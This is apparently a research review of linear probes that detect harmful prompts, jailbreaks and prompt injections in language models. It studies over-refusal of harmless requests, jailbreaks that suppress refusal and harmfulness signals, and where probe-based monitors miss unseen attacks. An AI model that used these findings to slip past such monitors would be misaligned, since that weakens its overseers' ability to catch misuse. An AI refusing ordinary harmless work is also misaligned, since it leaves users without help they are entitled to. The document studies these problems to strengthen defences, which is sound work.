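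Llorente-Saguer tested malicious-prompt probes on 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" chat model, which had the refusal direction removed from its weights. Each probe was a single direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. With the best method of fitting the direction, the average AUC was 0.982, and the abliterated models' scores were within 0.003 of the chat models'. Removing the refusal direction therefore barely affected how well the probes detected harmful requests.

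The base models had no chat training, yet within each family the AUC of the best method differed by at most 0.013 across the three versions. The probe may therefore be detecting the topic of a request, which any language model represents, rather than a judgement of harm that helps determine whether the chat model refuses. All the harmful prompts were plain requests, and Llorente-Saguer says such probes are most likely to fail on rewritten, adversarial prompts.

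The results also depend on which tokens the probe uses. On the four chat models, a direction computed from the last token was about 73° from one computed by taking each entry's maximum over all the prompt's tokens. Removing the last-token direction lowered AUC by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes at the last token, but changed it by at most 0.02 for probes that used the maximum.

Two directions can be far apart and still have the same effect, so the 73° angle is not evidence of two separate signals. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, two directions 81° apart both made replies open with refusal words. Used alone as classifiers, they ranked refusals with AUCs of 0.944 and 0.895. Llorente-Saguer accepts that the angle can't show whether the two directions are separate features or two views of one feature. The marker and steering experiments by Zhao and colleagues are better evidence of separation,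 because they changed the model's behaviour.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless task because the text involved looks dangerous. An example is a request to translate a violent sentence. Maskey and colleagues computed two directions from the same starting point:

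harmful-refusal direction = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

over-refusal direction = mean(harmless, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

They computed these directions for each task and measured how much of the set a single best direction could capture. On Llama-3.1-8B, it captured 80% for refusals of harmful requests but only 47% for over-refusals. They conclude that refusal of harmful requests is much the same across tasks, whereas over-refusal varies by task and occupies more dimensions.

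The gap is much smaller on the other two models, at 4 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 6 on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 33 on Llama. On Gemma, the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means parallel. Sampling noise may also inflate the gap on Llama. One task supplies 155 of the 233 over-refusals in the larger dataset, and no other task supplies more than 18. Averages over so few prompts would differ between tasks even if the underlying direction were the same.

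Removing the harmful-refusal direction in Llama cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. Maskey and colleagues emphasise that the intervention reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. But it also eliminated more than half of the over-refusals, so the two kinds of refusal must have much in common.

A probe trained only on refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones may fail to recognise many over-refusals. Maskey and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful prompts, and it was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. They warn that it may have relied on surface differences in the prompts, which came from different datasets. A text-only baseline like Kazei's would help to check this.

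### How harmfulness changes across jailbreak types

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared 26 jailbreak types on 352 harmful requests and seven models. For each type that worked well enough on a model, the researchers computed a "jailbreak vector", the average change that adding the jailbreak causes in activations at the end of the request. On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was between 0.49 and 0.66. If each vector consisted of a shared part plus an unrelated part specific to the attack, the shared part would make up about half to two-thirds of its squared length.

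Ball and colleagues then subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type while the model processed successful jailbreaks of that type and others. They repeated this after removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors. They had computed that direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites with similar wording, so it is less affected by differences between datasets than a direction computed from AdvBench and Alpaca. The table shows how many of the previously successful attacks still worked.

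| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without harmfulness subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

The table omits Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Ball and colleagues report the same mean and standard deviation for both models in the middle column, so at least one of those entries is probably a copying error.

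A vector from one jailbreak type can therefore stop most others. On every model in the table except MPT, much of this effect depends on harmfulness. Removing harmfulness made almost no difference on MPT, so the jailbreaks there must share something else. The effect that remained on the other models suggests that jailbreaks share another component there too.

Successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the request on most models, but the size of the reduction didn't correspond to the success rate. On Vicuna 13B, one of the two jailbreak types that lowered the signal most succeeded on only 33% of requests, while another type succeeded on 97%. On Qwen1.5 14B, one type lowered it relatively little and succeeded on 96%. Lowering the signal seems to be a common part of jailbreaking but not enough to predict which jailbreaks succeed.

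### What each view predicts for a new attack

These accounts make different predictions for a probe, because an attack can change the probe's score only by changing the activation. If an attack shifts the activation by s, the score before the sigmoid changes by w·s. We can split the shift into a part along the refusal direction and a remainder u specific to the attack:

s = −k r̂ + u, so the change in score = −k (w·r̂) + w·u

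Here k is the amount by which the attack lowers the refusal component. A refusal probe transfers well if its weights lie mostly along r̂ and w·u is small. If the weights also depend on features of the training attacks, w·u can be large and unpredictable for a new attack.

| What a successful new attack does | Refusal probe | Malicious-prompt probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers one signal for both harmfulness and refusal | Correctly predicts compliance | Misses the attack |
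| Lowers refusal but leaves harmfulness intact | Correctly predicts compliance | Catches the attack |
| Gets past refusal without lowering either signal | Wrongly predicts refusal | Catches the attack |

The first row affects how well monitoring can work. If attacks share one signal for harmfulness and refusal, the attacks that suppress it most will also be the hardest for a malicious-prompt probe to catch. If the signals are separate, a monitor could look for prompts that score high on harmfulness but low on predicted refusal, which would identify harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

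The leave-one-attack-out results of Kirch and colleagues come closest to testing whether probes can predict refusal on unseen attacks. Every prompt in their data contains a harmful request, so a jailbreak's success is roughly the opposite of refusal when the model understands the prompt. Accuracy on held-out attacks was mostly poor, which is evidence against the simplest form of the view that attacks share one internal signal. However, the probes had so little training data that they may have missed a signal that was there.

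A more direct test would compute r from plain harmful and harmless requests, score each prompt by r̂·x, and calculate the AUC for separating successful from failed prompts within each attack. No attack prompts would be used in training, so the score couldn't depend on features of particular attacks. Yu and colleagues and Ball and colleagues report average shifts and the effects of changing activations. Their results support a shared causal influence on refusal, but a direction that changes behaviour when researchers alter activations along it may still rank individual prompts poorly.

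As predicted, harmfulness remained detectable without refusal in Llorente-Saguer's abliterated models, but this has been shown only for plain requests. Unlike abliteration, which changes only the model's weights, an attack changes the prompt and can alter the harmfulness signal itself. Measurements by Ball and colleagues imply that a malicious-prompt probe aligned with their harmfulness direction would lose more recall on some jailbreak types than on others, and least on MPT 7B, where the signal changed least.

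## Training on one pair of datasets and testing on others

Probes trained to detect malicious prompts can miss undisguised harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others, where some of the probes missed nearly all the harmful requests. They concluded that such probes learn superficial patterns in the wording rather than harmfulness. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, and several later papers test its conclusion.

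### Recall on unfamiliar harmful requests

Wang and colleagues used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine (SVM) on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. An SVM places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. The boundary can be flat, which gives the SVM the same form as a linear probe, or curved, and they don't state which they used. They also don't state whether they wrapped the prompts in chat markers.

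The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each dataset supplied at most 500 prompts, so each probe had at most 1,000 training prompts, far fewer than the number of entries in a Llama-3.1-8B activation. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was between 98.8% and 100%. The unfamiliar test sets were HarmBench and AdvBench, both treated as entirely malicious, and Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. In each cell below, the first figure is for training on BeaverTailsEval and the second is for training on ForbiddenQuestions.

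| Model | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.5% / 7.5% | 34.2% / 11.9% | 15.4% / 9.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 16.5% / 0.0% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 20.8% / 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% / 7.5% | 41.7% / 15.2% | 14.0% / 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.0% / 0.5% | 16.7% / 0.4% | 14.4% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5% / 0.5% | 12.1% / 1.5% | 18.6% / 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.5% / 2.0% | 43.4% / 2.3% | 16.0% / 11.0% |
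| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.0% / 2.5% | 36.2% / 6.9% | 12.4% / 5.2% |

The choice of malicious training set mattered more than the choice of model. Every probe trained on BeaverTailsEval detected more of HarmBench than any probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions. In-distribution accuracy did not predict this difference. The two probes for Gemma-3-27B scored 100.0% and 99.4% on in-distribution prompts but detected 16.5% and 0.0% of HarmBench. Probes for larger models did no better, and in the Gemma and Llama families they did worse.

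The near-zero results may be due to the form of the prompts. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca can partly rely on the difference between a question and an instruction, which would make it more likely to classify AdvBench prompts as benign. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

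### Threshold and ranking

These figures don't show that the probes ranked harmful prompts below harmless ones, because they give recall at a single threshold. We can use the Dolly results to work out how good the ranking could have been. Let t be the share of HarmBench that a probe flags and f the share of Dolly that it flags. A flagged HarmBench prompt always outscores an unflagged Dolly prompt, and a flagged Dolly prompt always outscores an unflagged HarmBench prompt. The order within the remaining pairs is unknown, so

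t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For Gemma-3-27B trained on BeaverTailsEval, t is 0.165 and f is 0.208, so the AUC is between 0.13 and 0.83. Across the 14 probes, the upper limit ranges from 0.83 to 0.95. The published results are therefore compatible with either a fairly good ranking or a very poor one.

Changing the threshold would not let these probes catch most HarmBench attacks with few false positives. At the threshold used, every probe flagged at least 4.8% of Dolly. Limiting false positives on Dolly to 1% would require a higher threshold, which can't increase the number of attacks caught, so recall on HarmBench would be at most 30.5% for any of these probes and at most 7.5% for those trained on ForbiddenQuestions. In nine of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so flagging prompts at random at the same rate would have caught more of HarmBench.

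*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured threshold and ranking separately. Tsatsos trained a logistic regression on each of four base models, using XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts that use the same words. The unfamiliar test set, from OR-Bench, had 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 harmful ones. For the last column, Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest.

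| Classifier | AUC, held-out XSTest prompt types | AUC, OR-Bench | Harmful OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 | not reported |

The probe for Qwen2.5-32B ranked OR-Bench prompts fairly well, but its recall fell from 90% to 34% because harmful OR-Bench prompts scored lower than harmful XSTest prompts. Recall alone would have made this probe look almost useless. Ranking also got worse on all four models.

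Rewording has a similar effect on ranking. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, collected 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. Some are harmful requests written in slang, phrased as questions or placed inside a persuasive argument, and others are harmless requests with a jailbreak wrapper or a few violent words. Across 15 chat models, linear probes trained on 2,000 prompts per class had a median AUC of 0.81 on this set, compared with at least 0.998 on familiar data.

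A shifted threshold and a weaker ranking probably both contributed to the low recall that Wang and colleagues found, but nobody has measured how much each contributed for their probes. Training on a single malicious dataset also contributed, since David and Fomin found an AUC of 0.81 for HarmBench on Llama-3.1-8B after training on a dozen other datasets.

### Words and sentence form

Wang and colleagues ran three further tests to find out what the probes had learned. They began with naive Bayes, a classifier that sees only the text. It counts n-grams (runs of one, two or three words) and adds up how strongly each one points to either class:

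log-odds of "malicious" = log(prior odds) + Σ log [ P(n-gram | malicious) / P(n-gram | benign) ]

On familiar data, naive Bayes was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. The words alone are therefore enough to separate the usual benign and malicious datasets, so near-perfect accuracy on them is no evidence that a probe detects harm. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on the same words, because two classifiers can agree on familiar prompts and disagree on new ones, and Wang and colleagues tested naive Bayes only on familiar data.

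In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept the sentence form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts are benign, but the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of them correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. The share flagged also depended on the benign training set. On Gemma-3-4B, with MaliciousInstruct as the malicious training set, the probe flagged 89% of the cleaned prompts when the benign examples came from Alpaca and 63% when they came from Dolly.

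Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to sentence form, but the cleaned prompts also share other features with the originals. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to replace harmful words with harmless ones that sound or look similar, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A probe could be responding to the similar spelling or to the oddness of the resulting phrases.

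Many cleaned prompts were probably also near-copies of training prompts. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so a held-back fifth would contain 20, and accuracy on those could only be a multiple of 5%. Wang and colleagues report figures such as 11%, 17% and 19%, so unless these are averages over several splits, the test included cleaned versions of prompts that the probe had seen in training with the label "malicious". A probe with more weights than training prompts could flag those because it had nearly memorised the originals.

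In the third test, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o again to paraphrase the cleaned prompts, changing their form but not their harmless meaning. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which fits the claim about sentence form. But they never paraphrased the harmful originals. A probe that labelled everything in GPT-4o's usual style as benign would produce the same recovery, and it would miss every paraphrased attack. The reworded prompts of Mishra and colleagues partly fill this gap. Probes trained on more varied data reached an AUC of 0.81, so they keep some information about harm when the wording changes, though far from all of it.

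Probes also flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the probes of Wang and colleagues had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%. The paper gives only this range and no recall on XSTest's harmful prompts, so we can't tell how much a different threshold would help. It could help a lot, because in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding MaliciousInstruct to a probe's AdvBench training data raised the false-positive rate on these harmless prompts from 12% to 64% but lowered the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.78.

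### Other layers, classifiers and models

The choice of layer didn't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues repeated the AdvBench test on three models, with BeaverTailsEval as the malicious training set.

| Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94–98% | 23–33% |
| Middle | 99.6–99.9% | 32–46% |
| Last | 99.5–99.6% | 34–43% |

The first-layer result supports their view of the training data. At that layer, the last token's activation has taken in the other tokens through at most one round of attention, so it can hold little more than a rough record of which words occurred. A probe on that activation still separated the familiar datasets with at least 94% accuracy. Separating them therefore doesn't require understanding the request, and training on them doesn't favour a probe that uses such understanding over one that doesn't.

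On Gemma-3-4B, they also compared the SVM with logistic regression and a neural network of 100 hidden units. All three reached 99% on familiar prompts and about 23% to 30% on cleaned ones. On paraphrased prompts, the neural network reached 90% and the SVM 83%. They report results on unseen datasets only for the SVM, so we don't know whether logistic regression would also have caught almost none of HarmBench.

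Chat training made little difference to the probes' detection rates. Probes on the base versions of three models detected 33% to 47% of AdvBench examples, and probes on the chat versions detected 34% to 43%. Wang and colleagues describe the results as slightly better on the chat models, but in their table the probe on the base model did better in two of the three pairs.

### What activations add to the text

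If probes detected only surface features, a classifier trained on the same data but given only the text should do as well on new data. Mishra and colleagues trained three such classifiers on the same prompts as their probes. On the reworded prompts, a TF-IDF classifier had a median AUC of 0.75. The other two classifiers use sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. A logistic regression on these embeddings reached 0.79 and a small neural network 0.81, compared with 0.81 for the linear probe. The probe was clearly better than the embedding-based logistic regression on only three of the 15 models.

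The probe consistently outperformed the embedding-based logistic regression only when the harmful request came inside a persuasive argument. Its AUC was then 0.11 higher, with a clear difference on all 15 models. This advantage required 2,000 training prompts per class, several times as many as Wang and colleagues used.

Tsatsos found that the probes had a larger advantage on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share vocabulary, so keywords are a poor guide. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, the difference ranged from 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.20 on Qwen2.5-32B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

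There is good evidence that a probe trained on a typical pair of datasets may offer little more than a text classifier. But the claim that linear probes detect only surface patterns is too strong, at least for probes whose training data made such patterns less useful.

### The training contrast

Wang and colleagues present their findings as a limit of probing itself. Their experiments can't separate that from a limit of the training data, because no probe was trained on harmless prompts with the same sentence form as the malicious ones. If every training prompt of the form "How to make a …" is malicious, a probe that flags the form fits the data as well as one that flags the danger. The obvious control would have been to add some of the cleaned prompts to the training set, labeled "benign", and then test on cleaned prompts from another dataset.

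Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the information was available. They asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. A language model chooses between two such answers by comparing two weighted sums of its last activation, after a normalisation step, so a linear readout of the activation separated HarmBench from Dolly almost perfectly when the prompt included this question. The activation may hold less information about harm without the question, and they didn't test the cleaned prompts or XSTest this way.

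Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, ran the missing kind of control on probes for a related target, indirect injections in what an agent reads. In the usual training data, the negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position, length and formatting. The researchers added two kinds of matched negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They kept the classifier and layer fixed and changed only the training data. The figures are medians over six open models, in applications that the training data covered.

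| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

The probes had flagged look-alikes because the training data did not penalize them for it. Adding clean twins, which lack the attack's formatting, to the training negatives barely reduced these false positives, while adding look-alikes nearly eliminated them. In a fuller comparison, which also added plain-text attacks to the positives, the AUC for ranking attacks above their clean twins rose from 0.92 to 0.98, so the probes were not simply flagging fewer prompts of every kind.

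In new applications the gain was less clear. The share of clean twins flagged fell from 39% to 6%, but the share of plain-text attacks caught also fell, from 89% to 58%, and the AUC hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.92. Much of the reduction in false alarms there seems to have come from lower scores for both attacks and harmless text.

Matched negatives may also reduce false positives only on the kind of harmless prompt they represent. Mishra and colleagues drew many of their harmless training prompts from benchmarks of requests that sound dangerous. They set each probe's threshold to flag as many harmless but dangerous-sounding test prompts as the model refused. At that threshold, probes trained on 2,000 prompts per class caught a share of harmful prompts 47 to 57 percentage points higher than the share the models refused. A text-embedding classifier trained on the same prompts gained only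 3 points. But the linear probe at the user's last token also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused only 4% of these requests.

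## Holding out whole datasets on four models

A probe trained on one malicious and one benign dataset can separate them by almost any difference between the two. Training on many datasets should make such shortcuts less useful, because no single format or style marks every attack. Fomin tested this in February 2026 with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, using probes for malicious prompts rather than refusal. The probes still did much worse on datasets left out of training, and missed most attacks in some of them.

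### Seventeen probes for one score

The collection covers direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections, attempts to extract a secret password and ordinary text. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts. Malicious prompts make up 47% of the total. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3.5-4B or Qwen-3.5-2B.

Fomin uses leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO), which trains a probe on every dataset but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For HarmBench, the probe is trained on the 104,634 prompts in the other datasets and tested on HarmBench's 400. Each prompt gets one score, from the only probe not trained on its dataset, and Fomin uses these scores to calculate an accuracy for each dataset and one pooled AUC for the whole collection. There are 17 rounds instead of 18 because Fomin merged Mosscap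 and Gandalf, two password-extraction datasets that use the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Otherwise, a probe tested on one would have been trained on the other, which is very similar.

The comparison is ordinary five-fold cross-validation on random splits, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data. This gave an AUC between 0.996 and 0.999 on all four models.

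| Model | LODO AUC | Approximate drop from cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.912 | 8 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.920 | 8 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.845 | 15 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.829 | 17 points |

The two smallest models have the largest drops, but they also come from the same family, so these results can't separate the effect of size from that of family.

Testing on new prompts from the same sources doesn't reveal the problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama probe's AUC on those was 0.997. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a later study of prompt-injection detectors that classify text, measures the overlap between training and test data directly instead of inferring it from a drop in scores.

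Much of the high cross-validation score is explained by the make-up of the collection, in which 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. We can calculate from the published counts that a classifier given only the source dataset of each prompt would be right for 90% of prompts if it guessed the more common label in that dataset. Ranking prompts by the malicious share of their dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97, well above the 0.912 that the Llama probe achieves under LODO. A cross-validated AUC of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects attacks.

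### What the pooled score hides

The pooled AUC depends mostly on a few large datasets. BIPIA, LLMail and Mosscap supply 70% of the malicious prompts, while HarmBench supplies less than 1%. If the probe ranked every HarmBench prompt below every benign prompt instead of above, the pooled AUC would fall by less than 0.01. Fomin's confidence interval for the Llama score is only 0.004 wide, but it reflects the number of prompts, not the number of datasets.

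Fomin argues that the eight-point drop on Llama understates the problem, because the probe does well on several benign datasets in both tests. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, average accuracy falls by 12.5 points.

Pooling can also exaggerate the drop. When the pooled AUC compares an attack from HarmBench with an instruction from Dolly, the two scores come from different probes, one trained without HarmBench and the other without Dolly. In use, a single probe would score both, and its designers could train it on ordinary traffic from their application. The AUC might be higher for new attacks against benign prompts like those in the training data.

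### Results for each dataset

The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on each held-out dataset at a threshold of 0.5, using activations from the final layer. In the fourth column, the activations come from the marker that closes the user's turn, and in the fifth, they come from the last marker before the model replies.

| Dataset | Contents | Malicious | Accuracy, end of user's turn | Accuracy, last marker |
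|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | direct harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 100% | 42.8% | 65.0% |
| Yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 100% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% | 29.1% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool results | 100% | 98.9% | 94.9% |
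| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| WildJailbreak | role play and similar jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 69.1% | 71.0% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role play | 40% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| Deepset | overridden instructions, political bias | 37% | 77.7% | 85.3% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context | 30% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
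| Enron | company emails | 0% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| 10k Prompts | varied requests | 0% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| SoftAge | prompt-engineering examples | 0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| OpenOrca | ordinary instructions | 0% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The probe catches 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, although the two datasets look similar and each stays in the training data when the other is left out. On the same model, the probes that Wang and colleagues trained on a single pair of datasets caught at best about half as much of AdvBench and two thirds as much of HarmBench as this probe did, so more varied training data seems to have helped more with AdvBench. David and Fomin measured fairly good ranking, so the threshold is probably part of the problem on HarmBench.

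The probe wrongly flags 17% of the Enron emails, the highest rate for any benign source. This is probably because leaving out Enron removes the main source of harmless emails from the training data, while LLMail and BIPIA still supply emails that contain attacks. A probe trained on the remaining data can therefore learn to associate email formatting with attacks.

Accuracy on Jayavibhav is 25 points lower when the whole dataset is left out of training than when training includes other Jayavibhav prompts and accuracy is measured on the official test set. On SafeGuard the difference is only 1.2 points. Both datasets contain malicious and benign prompts, so single-class data can't be the whole explanation.

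A dataset's LODO score also depends on what else is in the training data. *Latent Undertow* used the same model and layer with a larger collection of 29 datasets. Its linear probe was less accurate on BIPIA (40%, compared with 63% here) but more accurate on Jayavibhav (77%, compared with 69%).

### From 99% to zero on the same attack

The models differ most on InjecAgent, where the Llama-3.1-8B probe catches 98.9% of attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe catches none. Recall doesn't always rise with model size, because in a partial run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Fomin found that the probe caught 29% of the attacks at layer 50 and 65% at the final layer.

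InjecAgent differs from the rest of the collection in form as well as content. Each prompt contains machine-readable descriptions of the available tools and a conversation in which a user makes a harmless request, the model calls a tool, and the tool's result contains an attacker's instruction. The benign sources consist of emails, questions and ordinary instructions, so when InjecAgent is left out, the probe has no comparable tool conversations to train on. If the unfamiliar format moves the activations for all InjecAgent prompts to one side of the probe's boundary, recall will be near 100% or near zero whether or not the probe detects the injected instruction.

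The Llama probe may catch 98.9% of the InjecAgent prompts only because it flags tool conversations. To check, Fomin would need harmless tool results in the same format. The zero on Qwen is equally hard to interpret, because every InjecAgent prompt is malicious and a lower threshold might catch them all. InjecAgent supplies only 2% of the malicious prompts, so the reversal accounts for at most about two of the eight points between the two models' pooled AUCs.

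### Layer and token position

Moving from the end of the user's turn to the last marker raises recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% and lowers it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. Average accuracy, weighted by dataset size, falls only from 81.8% to 78.9% because gains on some datasets offset much of the losses on others.

Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is easiest to read at the last marker, which suggests one possible explanation. A direct request for harmful help may trigger a refusal signal there that a probe can use. An instruction buried in an email may not, because the model treats the email as something to process. Probe performance on AdvBench and WildJailbreak also improves at the last marker, which fits this account, but performance on BIPIA hardly changes, and Fomin didn't measure refusal.

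Earlier layers mostly do worse, especially on indirect injections. At layer 19 (counting from 0 to 31), recall on LLMail is 58% and accuracy on BIPIA is 7%. Layer 27 has the best average, at 82.3%, half a point above the final layer. It catches 84% of LLMail, compared with 71% at the final layer, but only 73% of Mosscap, compared with 79%.

A developer doesn't know in advance which setting will suit an unseen attack, so we can't solve this by choosing the best setting for each attack. A setting that performs well on average can still perform poorly on a new one.

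### Thresholds on new datasets

Fomin also found the threshold that gave the highest F1 on each mixed dataset. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are malicious. The best thresholds ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on Deepset, but by less than one point on Jayavibhav. The low accuracy on Jayavibhav therefore comes mostly from how the classifier ranks prompts, which a new threshold won't fix.

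The F1 on BIPIA is less informative about the probe because 95% of the prompts are malicious, so flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.98. A very low threshold therefore gives a high F1 even if the probe ranks prompts badly, as it does here, with an AUC of about 0.65.

Using a single threshold is one way to make comparisons fairer. *Gate AI* (2026) does this across 16 public benchmarks, with at most 1% false positives overall. Fomin instead matched the probe's false-positive rate to that of each of three existing detectors: PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta; Llama Guard 3, a Llama model fine-tuned to classify unsafe content; and Llama-3.1-8B itself, instructed to label the prompt as safe or unsafe. The percentages are shares of attacks caught.

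| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Tool-result injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | not tested | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | not tested | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 22% | 32% |
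| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 95% | 63% |

Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, says the probe leads on indirect and tool-based attacks. That is true at the two looser thresholds, but at 0.4% false positives PromptGuard 2 catches 37% of indirect injections and the probe catches 21%. The tool-based results have the same weakness as before, because the false-positive rates come from benign prompts that contain no tool results. Fomin also set the probe's thresholds using the held-out benign prompts, which a developer facing new traffic couldn't do.

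All of these attacks are fixed texts, written without knowledge of the probe. An attacker who could test prompts against the probe would probably find ones it misses more often. Fomin treats this as a separate question and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to them.

### Telling the datasets apart

Probes can recognise datasets only if the activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin checked this by training a second classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was 89% accurate on ordinary activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing at random among the 18 datasets and about 14% for always choosing the largest one.

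Accuracy was even higher, at 96.6%, on features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separately trained network that represents an activation as a long list of features, nearly all with a strength of zero. The SAE for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, which would let them see which concepts a classifier uses. A linear probe on SAE features multiplies the strength z_j of each feature j by a coefficient w_j and adds the results. In one of Fomin's examples, a role-play jailbreak activates a feature associated with toxic role play at a strength of 1.62. The feature's coefficient is 9.84, so it adds about 15.9 to the sum.

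High accuracy at identifying a prompt's dataset shows that the malicious-prompt probe could use a shortcut, but not that it does. Some differences between datasets are also legitimate evidence of an attack. Mosscap is easy to recognise partly because every prompt is about a password, and trying to extract a password is what makes the prompt an attack.

### Coefficient retention

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compares each coefficient in a probe trained on all the data with the same coefficient when one dataset is missing:

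r_j = the smallest value, over all held-out datasets i, of w_j(without i) / w_j

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 4.0 in the full probe, 3.8 with Enron held out, and 0.12, its lowest value, with Jayavibhav held out. Its retention is 0.12 / 4.0, or 0.03, so nearly all its weight came from Jayavibhav. Fomin found a feature with a retention of 3% for the same reason. It was active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones and would have passed a simpler check. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign.

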